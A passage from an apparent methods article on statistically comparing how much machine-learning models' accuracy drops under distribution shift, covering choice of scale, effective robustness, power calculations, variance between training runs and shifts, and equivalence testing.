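In the invented example, the new method starts 2 points ahead of the baseline and ends 2 points behind, so it degrades more on every scale. It keeps 87% of its accuracy against the baseline's 91%, its errors grow 2.5 times against 1.8, and its log-odds fall by 1.06 against 0.68. The paired test gives p = 0.08 in log-odds and 0.09 in points. But neither the lead nor the deficit is significant, so the true scores may not cross.

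One could object that machine learning is different from psychology. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model cares about the number of wrong diagnoses, not a hidden quantity behind the accuracy. Percentage points are therefore the right scale for that hospital, and Models A and B each make 100 more mistakes per thousand patients after the shift.

The objection holds as long as the author's claim is about numbers of mistakes. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe how easily psychologists go from a true statement about the share of words people recalled to a doubtful one about their ability to recall. An author who goes from "both models lose 10 points" to "the models are equally robust" does the same. Step 5 of the five-step argument, that the method did not cause the drop, goes further because it is about what happens inside the models. Equal drops in points are weak support for it when, in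 the same data, one model's errors triple and the other's grow by half.

Authors should therefore choose the scale before they see the results and say why it suits their claim. Points suit a claim about how many extra mistakes users will face. Growth in errors suits a product that users already rely on to be nearly always right. To compare models whose original scores are far apart, researchers have tried to find a scale on which ordinary models follow a common pattern.

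### Robustness relative to expected accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, began with two models much like A and B. The accuracy of one falls from 80% to 75%, and that of the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test set but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. To decide which is more robust, the researchers wanted to know what accuracy a model with a given original score should normally reach after the shift.

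They tested 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took the 78 that had no special training for robustness as the standard. They plotted each model's original accuracy against its shifted accuracy, with both on a log-odds scale, and fitted a straight line. For one shifted test set, made by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's own, the fit was almost perfect. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below this line:

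*effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the original accuracy*

A model with no special robustness scores about zero, however much its accuracy drops. Most techniques meant to make models robust also scored close to zero on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Three such models were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

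Training that makes a model lose less accuracy than expected under a shift can still leave it less accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues also tested models trained to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. The tests used sets of nearly identical video frames and counted only the worst frame in each set. On one of these tests, the models averaged 6.7 points above the line, but those based on ResNet50, a common network, were 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without this training. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they were still behind after the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore recommended also reporting relative robustness, which is how much a technique raises or lowers the shifted accuracy of the model it modifies.

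In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. On new versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. They used a probit scale, which converts percentages using the bell curve and behaves much like log-odds.

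If a line like this holds, ordinary models do not all lose the same number of points. Suppose Model A is on the line and, for simplicity, the shift lowers every ordinary model by the same amount on the probit scale. A model that starts at 80% would then fall to about 59%. Model B fell only to 70%, about 11 points better than expected. An author who reported that A and B "degrade equally" would overlook a large difference in robustness.

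The difference in drops is a kind of effective robustness that assumes the new method, starting at 92%, should lose the same 8 points as the baseline and score 84%. Its actual score of 80% is 4 points short. If we instead assume equal losses on the probit scale, the new method should score 85%, and the shortfall is 5 points. A single baseline cannot show which assumption is right, because any number of lines pass through one point. Fitting a line requires scores from many models.

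The pattern also has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues reported. In one, models trained to detect cancer in breast tissue slides from some hospitals were tested on slides from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the original test set scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the shifted one. The spread remained large after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. On this shift, a baseline with the same original accuracy is of little use for predicting how much accuracy a new method should lose.

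*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) confirmed that the line fails on the breast tissue images. It also found no linear relation on a set of wildlife photographs, where Miller and colleagues had found a loose one. The study offers a way to check for the pattern without labels for the shifted data, using agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. Across eight datasets, original and shifted agreement between pairs of models followed a line when original and shifted accuracy did, and not otherwise. An author with several trained models can therefore test whether a line is plausible before labeling the new data.

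*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data, combined with input features that are irrelevant to the task, can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse after a shift. It also proved, for simple linear classifiers, a lower bound on the error that such conditions can cause. A new method that beats its baseline by 2 points on the original test set and loses to it by 2 points after the shift could be an example. To find out, the team would have to train a range of ordinary models on its own data, plot their scores on both test sets, and see where the new method falls.

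## How much data it takes to see unequal degradation

In the invented example, the paired comparison gave a 4-point difference in drops with p = 0.09. The more often the test would miss a real difference, the weaker this non-significant result is as evidence of equal degradation. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a test of whether it is fair has a power of about 46% with 100 tosses.

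### Calculating power

Suppose the new method's true drop is 4 points larger than the baseline's, and the team repeats its evaluation many times with 500 fresh items in each test set. The estimates of this difference would average about 4 points, with a standard error of 2.36 points.

1. The test gives a significant result when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 4.63 points.
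2. That threshold lies 0.63 points above the centre of the estimates, or 0.27 standard errors.
3. In a bell curve, about 39% of values lie more than 0.27 standard errors above the centre.

The power is therefore about 39%, and the team would miss a real 4-point difference about three times in five.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a 4-point difference, the standard error has to fall from 2.36 points to 1.43. Because it shrinks with the square root of the number of items, this takes about 1,370 items per test set. The general formula is:

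*items per test set = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (true difference)²*

The variance here is the sum of the variances of the two leads, 0.0996 + 0.1796 = 0.279. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same formula to compare two language models on one test. In its example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so it recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000.

| True difference in drops | Power with 500 items per set (paired) | Items per set for 80% power, paired | Items per set for 80% power, unpaired |
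|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 22,000 | 37,000 |
| 2 points | 14% | 5,500 | 9,200 |
| 4 points | 39% | 1,370 | 2,300 |
| 8 points | 92% | 340 | 580 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of items needed. With 1,370 items, the team would also have an 80% chance of ruling out an 8-point difference if the true difference is 4 points, because 8 is as far from 4 as 4 is from zero. Variation between training runs would raise all these requirements.

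The formula needs the models' disagreement rates, which a team has to guess before it collects the data. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that disagreement on validation data predicted disagreement on test data almost perfectly for one language benchmark, but they limited this method to cases without a shift. In the invented example, disagreement rises from 10% of items to 18% after the shift. A team that assumed 10% for both sets would collect about 980 items per set and have 66% power instead of 80%.

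Shifted data are often scarcer than original data. If the team had 5,000 original items but still only 500 shifted ones, its power to detect a 4-point difference would rise from 39% to 54%. Even an unlimited original test set would raise it only to 56%, because the lead on the shifted set would still be uncertain.

Standard sample-size calculators can mislead too. Many handle only unpaired comparisons, so a user may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the answer by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tried this with five formulas and tools for one pair of models. Three gave 515 items instead of the correct 1,028, because the adjusted figure covered the variance of only one model's score.

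A team can also estimate power by simulation instead of formulas, as Card and colleagues recommend. It picks a plausible probability for each of the four joint outcomes on each test set, draws thousands of artificial datasets, and runs its planned test on each. The share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction estimates the power. Simulation also works for scores with no simple power formula, and the team can repeat it for several assumed differences.

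### Why two drops are harder to compare than to detect

Detecting the baseline's 8-point drop with 80% power takes about 290 items per test set. Detecting the 4-point difference between the two models' drops takes about 2,300 in an unpaired analysis, or eight times as many. The variance roughly doubles because a difference in drops combines four scores instead of two, and the requirement is multiplied by another four because the difference is half the size of the baseline's drop. Pairing reduces the requirement to 1,370 items, which is still nearly five times as many as the baseline's drop requires.

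This is a known problem with interactions in general. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman considers an experiment that treats half the people in each of two equal groups. The main effect is the average effect of the treatment across everyone, and the interaction is the difference between its effects in the two groups. Estimating the interaction combines four quarters of the sample instead of comparing two halves, which doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is four times smaller, so detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

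In terms of drops, Gelman's case is one model that loses 25 points and another that loses 15, so the average drop is 20 points and the difference between the drops is 10. An evaluation with 80% power to detect the average drop would have about 10% power to detect the difference. The few significant results would exaggerate the difference to more than three times its true size on average.

The factor of 16 rests on several assumptions:

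- The four cells of the experiment have equal numbers of observations and about the same variance.
- "Main effect" means the average over both groups. If it means the effect in one group, the interaction's standard error is only about 1.4 times as large, which gives a factor of 8.
- The interaction is half the size of the main effect. If they are equal, as with drops of 30 and 10 points, the factor is 4. If one model loses 40 points and the other none, it is 1.
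- The aim is statistical power in a conventional analysis, not a Bayesian estimate.

The assumed size of the difference relative to the average drop matters most, and Gelman defends his assumption only as a reasonable default. In the invented example, the average drop is 10 points and the difference is 4, so without pairing, detecting the difference takes 25 times as much data as detecting the average drop. Pairing lowers that factor to about 10, because the effect of items that are hard for both models cancels when one drop is subtracted from the other but remains in their average.

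The research-methods blog Data Colada reaches a similar conclusion about follow-up studies meant to show that some change of conditions removes an earlier effect. If the original study had 80% power and the follow-up uses the same number of people per cell, the follow-up has only 51% power to detect the difference between the two effects, even if the effect vanishes. If the effect shrinks by 70%, the follow-up needs four times as many people per cell to reach 80% power. The same would apply if a baseline loses 10 points under shift and a new method loses 3. A paper could have enough data to establish the baseline's drop but too little to show that the new method is more robust.

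### When a null result supports equality

A non-significant result can count as evidence for equal drops, and power determines how strong that evidence is. If the drops are equal, a test at the 0.05 level is non-significant 95% of the time. If they differ by a stated amount, it is non-significant with probability 1 − power. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

*likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.05) / (1 − power)*

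At 39% power, a non-significant result is about 1.6 times (0.95 / 0.61) as likely if the drops are equal as if they differ by 4 points. If those two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a non-significant result alone should raise the probability of equal drops from 50% to about 61%. At 95% power, the ratio is 19 and the probability should rise to 95%. That is why Neyman thought that power above 0.95 changes the situation radically.

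The ratio always refers to one stated difference, and a large ratio against 4 points does not carry over to smaller ones:

| Items per test set | Power against 4 points | Equal drops v. 4-point difference | Power against 1 point | Equal drops v. 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 1.6 | 7% | 1.02 |
| 1,370 | 80% | 4.8 | 11% | 1.07 |
| 2,270 | 95% | 19 | 15% | 1.1 |

With 2,270 items per test set, a non-significant result is good evidence against a 4-point difference but almost no evidence against a 1-point difference. Equally good evidence against a 1-point difference would take about 36,000 items per test set. A paper that reports high power therefore has to state the size of the difference it had that power to detect, and readers have to decide whether smaller differences matter to them, as a 1-point difference might well matter to a hospital.

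Authors can exploit this freedom. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) describes a lawsuit over whether the drug gabapentin raises the risk of suicidality. A defence expert calculated that the trials had 80% power, but only to detect a risk 3.18 times that of patients on a placebo. The expert had also taken the placebo rate from trials of many other drugs, where it was more than four times as high as in the gabapentin trials. With the rate from the gabapentin trials, which had recorded three cases in total, the power to detect a doubled risk was under 10%. In the same way, the team in the invented example could truthfully report that 500 items gave 92% power to detect an 8-point difference.

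A second problem remains even when an author fixes a sensible difference in advance. The likelihood ratio above uses only the fact that p was above 0.05, so it is the same for p = 0.06 and p = 0.95. In a hypothetical trial from Greenland, 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment and 32 of 1,000 on a placebo have an adverse event. The result is non-significant (p = 0.07), and the power to detect a doubled risk is over 85%. But the observed risk ratio is 1.5, which is proportionally closer to 2 than to 1, and the likelihood ratio from the full data is 2.3 to 1 in favour of a doubled risk over no effect.

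In the invented example too, a reader who knows only that the result was non-significant should favour equal drops over a 4-point difference by 1.6 to 1. Once the reader knows that the estimate was 4 points, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of the 4-point difference. The odds change because non-significant estimates range from zero to 4.6 points, and 4 is near the top of that range.

In Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), Mayo replies to Greenland that the mistake lies in misusing power analysis, not in power analysis itself. The two positions are compatible in practice. High power against a stated difference makes a non-significant result informative about that difference, but anyone who has the estimate and its standard error should use them instead. The likelihood ratio is most useful to a reader who has only the phrase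 "no significant difference" and the test set sizes.

### Power calculated from the observed difference

After a non-significant result, an author might calculate the test's power by treating the observed difference as the true one, and reviewers sometimes request this. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) listed 19 journals that had published recommendations for calculating power after an experiment, two of which required or requested it. Hoenig and Heisey showed that this "observed power" adds nothing, because the p-value determines it completely. For the tests used here, p = 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, p = 0.09 to about 39% and p = 0.29 to about 18%.

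The 39% calculated for the invented example is observed power if the team chose 4 points because it had observed 4 points. The same calculation is informative only if the team had another reason to care about 4 points, for example because a larger loss would make the new method useless to the hospital. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also cites earlier warnings that the criticism of observed power does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection.

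Observed power also leads to a contradiction, which Hoenig and Heisey call the power approach paradox. A non-significant result with p = 0.06 has higher observed power than one with p = 0.6. Someone who reads high observed power as support for the null hypothesis would therefore take p = 0.06 as better evidence of equality, even though a smaller p-value is usually read as stronger evidence against the null.

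Treating a non-significant result from a high-powered test as proof of equality can count more data against equality, even when the difference used to calculate power is fixed in advance. Suppose two drops count as equal when their difference is non-significant and the test had at least 80% power to detect a 4-point difference. With 1,370 items per set, an estimated difference of up to 2.8 points would pass. With 22,000 items, anything above 0.7 points would fail. An estimate of 1 point, with an interval from about 0.3 to 1.7, would therefore fail even though it shows that the difference is well below 4 points. Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead, which become easier to satisfy as the data improve.

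### Power in AI evaluation

In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated the power of comparisons in language-processing research. They studied GLUE, then a popular set of language tests, and a related question-answering test. For the three smallest GLUE test sets, the average reported improvement was well below the smallest difference that a comparison with the best existing model could detect with 80% power. On one set of 1,821 film-review sentences, the average improvement was 0.57 points and the smallest detectable difference was 1.02. They predicted that only 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power. For machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

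These benchmarks are old, but larger ones have not removed the problem. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that for 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a difference as large as the observed one with 80% power. This was true of every pair within 2 points, and of four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this measure carries the same information as the p-value, as Hoenig and Heisey would expect. It is still useful for planning because it gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of that size.

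Safety tests have even less power, because harmful answers are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often eight test suites, most of them collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output, would detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% for one model to 0.5% for a new one. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. A laboratory that found "no significant difference" between the two models with the 250-prompt suite would have learned very little about whether the harm rate had halved.

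The exact percentages depend on the harm rates, which Kaur assumed from published estimates. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power. The calculation also treats the two models' results as separate samples, and pairing them could reduce the number of prompts needed if both models fail on the same prompts. But comparing the two models' drops would involve four harm rates instead of two, so if the rates are similar, detecting a difference of the same size would take about twice as many prompts per sample.

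The same analysis applies the likelihood ratio to a test in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. This result favours a true harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, because a model with either of the lower rates would probably pass. As with the 1-point difference in drops, a null result can be strong evidence against an effect of one size but very little evidence against a smaller one.

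A few papers now report the smallest difference their data could detect. *PolyRoute* (2026) presents a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, so at a stricter 0.01 threshold the smallest detectable difference among them is 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between them, 2.8 points. A single language has only about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points for the difference to be detectable, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

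*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) compares ways of storing a language model's long-term memories so that other models interpret them consistently. On 172 items, one processing step changed the measure of inconsistency by 0.009 (p = 0.46). The researchers calculated that the smallest change they could have detected was about 0.033. They concluded that their data could not distinguish no effect from a true effect too small to detect, which fits the result at least as well.

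## Variation between test items, training runs and shifts

In the invented example, the team trained each method once and collected shifted data from one source. The 2.4-point standard error covers only the variation from the choice of test items. Retraining with another random seed would give different drops, because the seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The drops would also change if the shifted data came from another hospital.

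The wording of a claim determines which of these sources of variation an author has to account for:

| Claim | Sources of variation | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| These two trained models lose equally at hospital B | Test items | One run per method, many items |
| These two methods lose equally at hospital B | Test items, training runs | Several runs per method |
| These two methods lose equally under distribution shift | Test items, training runs, shifts | Several runs per method, tested on many shifts |

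A hospital choosing between two trained models needs only the claim about those models. A developer who will train one of the methods on new data needs the claim about the methods, because the next training run will produce a different model. A researcher who trains each method once, uses one shifted test set and writes that "the methods degrade equally under distribution shift" has measured the variation between test items, but not between training runs or shifts.

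### Run variance and item variance

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the first two sources with a two-level model. The measured score of one training run has three parts:

*measured score = method's average over all possible runs + this run's deviation + item noise*

Item noise is the error from testing on a limited sample of items. It averages zero for any given run, so the variances add up:

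*variance of a measured score = run variance + item variance*

The variance of the difference between two methods is the sum of this total for both methods, divided by the number of runs per method, provided that each run has its own test items. A larger test set reduces only the item variance. Knopov and Shvai derive this for the AUC, but the same reasoning applies to a drop in performance.

Suppose each method's drop would vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, even with unlimited test data. The difference between one run of each method then has a variance of 2² + 2² = 8 squared points from the training runs, plus 5.6 from the test items.

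| Design | Run variance | Item variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run per method, 500 items per test set | 8 | 5.6 | 3.7 points |
| 1 run per method, 5,000 items per test set | 8 | 0.56 | 2.9 points |
| 1 run per method, unlimited items | 8 | 0 | 2.8 points |
| 10 runs per method, 500 new items per test set each time | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |

With the original 500 items, the 95% interval for the difference in drops widens from [−0.6, +8.6] points to [−3.2, +11.2]. The team could not have calculated the wider interval from its own data, because one run per method doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

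Researchers usually test all their runs on the same items, which complicates the last row. If the 500 images happen to favour the baseline, they do so in every run, so adding runs does not average this out. The spread between runs shows only how uncertain the difference is on that test set. In an example from Knopov and Shvai, all 25 runs of a language model correctly classified the same 82% of 872 film-review sentences. The variance expected from drawing new sentences was 3.6 times the variance between the runs' scores. Reporting only the spread between runs would make the result look more stable than it would be on new reviews.

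Test items can also be related to each other. Suppose the 500 photographs in each test set came from 100 patients, five each, and the gaps between the models on any two photographs of the same patient had a correlation of 0.5. The item variance would triple (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3), and the item-only standard error would rise from 2.4 to 4.1 points. The team should then resample patients instead of photographs. Similarly, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) resample participants or whole households, along with training runs, in their study of home-sensor records, *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*.

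### Intervals that leave out a level

Knopov and Shvai simulated what happens when researchers ignore the variation between runs. They gave two methods the same true average AUC, let individual runs vary around it, and generated 1,000 experiments for each setting. In each experiment, they computed a 95% interval for the difference between the methods by resampling only the test items. When runs varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the interval contained the true difference of zero only about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because it narrowed the interval as well as improving the estimate.

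A confidence interval that accounts only for variation between test items can make two equal methods look different. It can also support a false claim of equality, because a narrow interval around zero seems to rule out differences that another set of training runs might easily show.

A two-level bootstrap resamples both training runs and test items. Each repetition draws runs at random from each method, with repeats allowed, then draws one set of items and scores all the chosen runs on it. In the same simulation, the resulting interval contained the true difference about 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight. With two runs, the interval is still too narrow because resampling two values understates the variance of their average by half. When runs barely varied, the interval was wider than necessary and contained the true difference 98–100% of the time.

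Measurements on real systems fit the model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser with six seeds and compared its errors across groups of speakers. For the group with the most errors, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the item-only interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. When they enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the item-only interval for their measure of inequality between groups narrowed by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation between runs fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

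*The FID Lottery* (2026) similarly reports that retraining an image generator changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as generating a new sample of images did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance in its experiments. It treats repeated runs of one unchanged recipe as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", a useful standard for judging any claimed difference between two methods.

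### Runs that agree before the shift and disagree after it

The spread in accuracy between training runs differs greatly from task to task. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that researchers had trained from scratch and then adapted to several tasks using the same recipe. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 6.1 points on RTE, a much smaller set of similar questions. Researchers therefore cannot use an estimate of the spread from one dataset for another, even with the same model.

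Training runs that score almost the same on the original test set can differ widely after a shift. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of its last layer and the order of the examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another that reuses its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all the cases where shared words were misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

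Two runs of this method would typically differ by more than the improvements many papers claim. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the gap between two random runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2) and exceeds 10 points more than half the time. A researcher who labeled one run "new method" and the other "baseline" would often find a large difference between their drops in accuracy. HANS is an extreme case, however, and accuracy was fairly consistent in its other five categories.

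D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem was widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the original test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier 50 times:

| Test set | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
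|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original) | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread grew 24-fold under one shift and doubled under the other, although the average drop was at least 50 points under both. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to how much it varies. In a separate test, ten runs of a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers checked that the smaller number of photographs from that camera did not explain this (p = 0.007).

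More recent systems also vary more between training runs under shift. The six runs of Ginjala and colleagues differed by 0.04 points in word error rate on audiobook speech like their training data, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The best run on audiobooks was the worst on the other collection. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed on differences between groups but did not remove it. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains one language model to teach another, reports a standard deviation over three runs of 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also found more variation between runs under larger shifts.

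A researcher therefore cannot find a typical run by looking at original scores. Choosing the run with the highest original score can itself create a drop. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this effect on leaderboards, where the top score reflects luck as well as ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high, so the leaders should lose about that much on new tasks of exactly the same kind, without any shift. If a team picks its new method from many variants by original score but compares it with a baseline that someone else fixed earlier, selection alone will add to the difference in drops.

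### Comparisons with three runs

Rahman and colleagues trained each of their glaucoma networks three times, and many other researchers also stop at three. Three runs can reveal run-to-run variation but are rarely enough to measure it. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three variants of an image-recognition system with three runs each. Their average accuracies are 85.1%, 85.2% and 85.3%. The two closest variants differ by 0.03 points, but the 95% interval for that difference extends from −1.8 to +1.7 points. The researchers say their study does not establish equivalent performance.

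The interval is so wide because a standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain. A *t*-test allows for this by widening the interval from the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side to 4.3 for three matched pairs of runs, or 2.8 for three separate runs per method.

In the invented example, suppose again that each method's drop varies across training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and that the true difference between the methods is 4 points. Even with unlimited test items, three runs per method would give only about 46% power, because the observed difference would typically have to reach 4.5 points to be significant. A non-significant result would be weak evidence of equality, since it would be only about 1.8 times as likely if the drops were equal as if they differed by 4 points. Five runs per method would raise the power to about 79%.

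A comparison with few runs can also miss rare failures. Knopov and Shvai looked at 1,000 runs of a small image classifier. Most scored close together, but a minority did much worse, and the worst was 8 points below the median. Three random runs would include none of the worst 5% about 86% of the time. If a new method occasionally fails badly under shift and the baseline does not, a comparison with three runs will usually miss the difference.

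A few training runs can be enough to show a difference between models when it is large. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one whose design makes it handle rotated scenes in the same way as upright ones, using a simulated object-pushing task. Over five runs, the ordinary network's error at unfamiliar orientations grew by between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees. The other network's error grew by 0.3 degrees in one run and shrank slightly in the other four. These ranges do not overlap, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

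Researchers also have to decide what counts as a run. Many methods start from a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and researchers usually download one such model and repeat only the final stage of training. Knopov and Shvai point out that this tests the method with only one starting model, and a different one could also have changed the result. On their three language tasks, the final stage accounted for more of the variance than the starting model, but the starting model still mattered.

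### How far results from a few shifts generalise

Even a perfect measurement of the difference in drops at hospital B would not establish the difference at hospital C, because the difference may change from one shift to the next. Adding more test items from hospital B or more training runs does not measure how much it changes.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark questions in ways that should not change the correct answers, and measured how much accuracy language models lost. The results for two models from 2025, each averaged over six benchmarks, depend on the kind of change:

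| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5's drop | GPT-5's drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | +2.8 |
| Extra characters before and after the question | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | −1.1 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 points | 4.8 points | +3.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 points | 5.7 points | +5.3 |

Each drop is the largest that any change of that kind caused. GPT-5 would have appeared slightly more robust in a test of extra characters alone, but far less robust in a test of paraphrasing alone. Among six other models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

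GPT-5 lost about 2.6 points more on average. If these four kinds of change were a random sample of all such changes, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from −1.7 to +6.8 points. The uncertainty comes from variation among the four differences, so it would remain even if each drop were measured exactly.

The same calculation shows how many shifts an author needs. Suppose the difference in drops varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and items and runs add no further uncertainty:

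| Number of shifts | Half-width of the 95% interval for the average difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 4.8 points |
| 6 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points |

If the average difference over three shifts were zero, one method could still lose 7 points more than the other across shifts in general. Most papers on distribution shift could not support a claim that two drops are equal to within 2 points, even using the six-shift row.

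The bootstrap is also unreliable with so few shifts. If the new method loses more on all three shifts, it will lose more in every resample, and the interval for the difference will exclude zero. But if each shift were equally likely to favour either method, all three would favour the same method 25% of the time. With five shifts this would happen about 6% of the time, and with six about 3%, so six is the smallest number for which a unanimous result is significant at the 0.05 level.

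Resampling works better on large collections. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting models on 100 tasks from 96 datasets, using 1,000 bootstrap resamples of whole tasks instead of test items. The best model, Chronos-2, stays clearly ahead of the others. The results of the next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, overlap so much that either could come second in a benchmark with a different mix of tasks. Researchers could use this procedure for shifts by resampling the shifted datasets and recomputing the average difference between two models' performance drops each time.

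One objection is that the shifts are not a random sample. Researchers use the datasets that are available, so they cannot use resampling to learn about kinds of shift they left out. Knopov and Shvai similarly argue that new benchmark items from the same source do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of source. Authors can at least check whether one kind of data dominates the results. Shchur and colleagues gave every field the same total weight, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But if a team has six shifted datasets from six hospitals that all use the same camera, such a check cannot show how the methods would compare on a new camera.

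An author with three to six shifts can still make a useful claim by naming them, such as "At these four hospitals, the new method's drop was between 1 point smaller and 5 points larger than the baseline's." The claim applies only to those hospitals, but it is accurate, and a reader at a fifth can judge which of the four is most like their own. When some of the datasets are small, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates the results on all the datasets together. This makes the estimates for small datasets less erratic, but three or four datasets still give little information about how much the difference varies between shifts.

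## Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

In the invented example, the paired 95% interval for the difference in drops runs from −0.6 to +8.6 points, so the data are consistent with no difference and with a difference of 8 points. If the team had instead tested about 43,000 items per set and observed a difference of 0.1 points, the interval would run from −0.4 to +0.6 points. Both results are non-significant, but only the larger evaluation rules out a difference of 1 point.

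An interval lets readers apply their own standards. A hospital that can tolerate an extra loss of 10 points can get its answer from the smaller evaluation, but one that can tolerate only 2 points cannot. To claim that two drops are equal, however, an author has to say which differences count as equal, because no amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero. The equivalence margin is the largest difference too small to matter. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, so rejecting it supports practical equality. A team with too little data will therefore usually fail to show equality, whereas in an ordinary test it would usually fail to show a difference.

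According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1954 testing whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. The idea became routine in drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs about as much of it as of the original.

### The two one-sided tests

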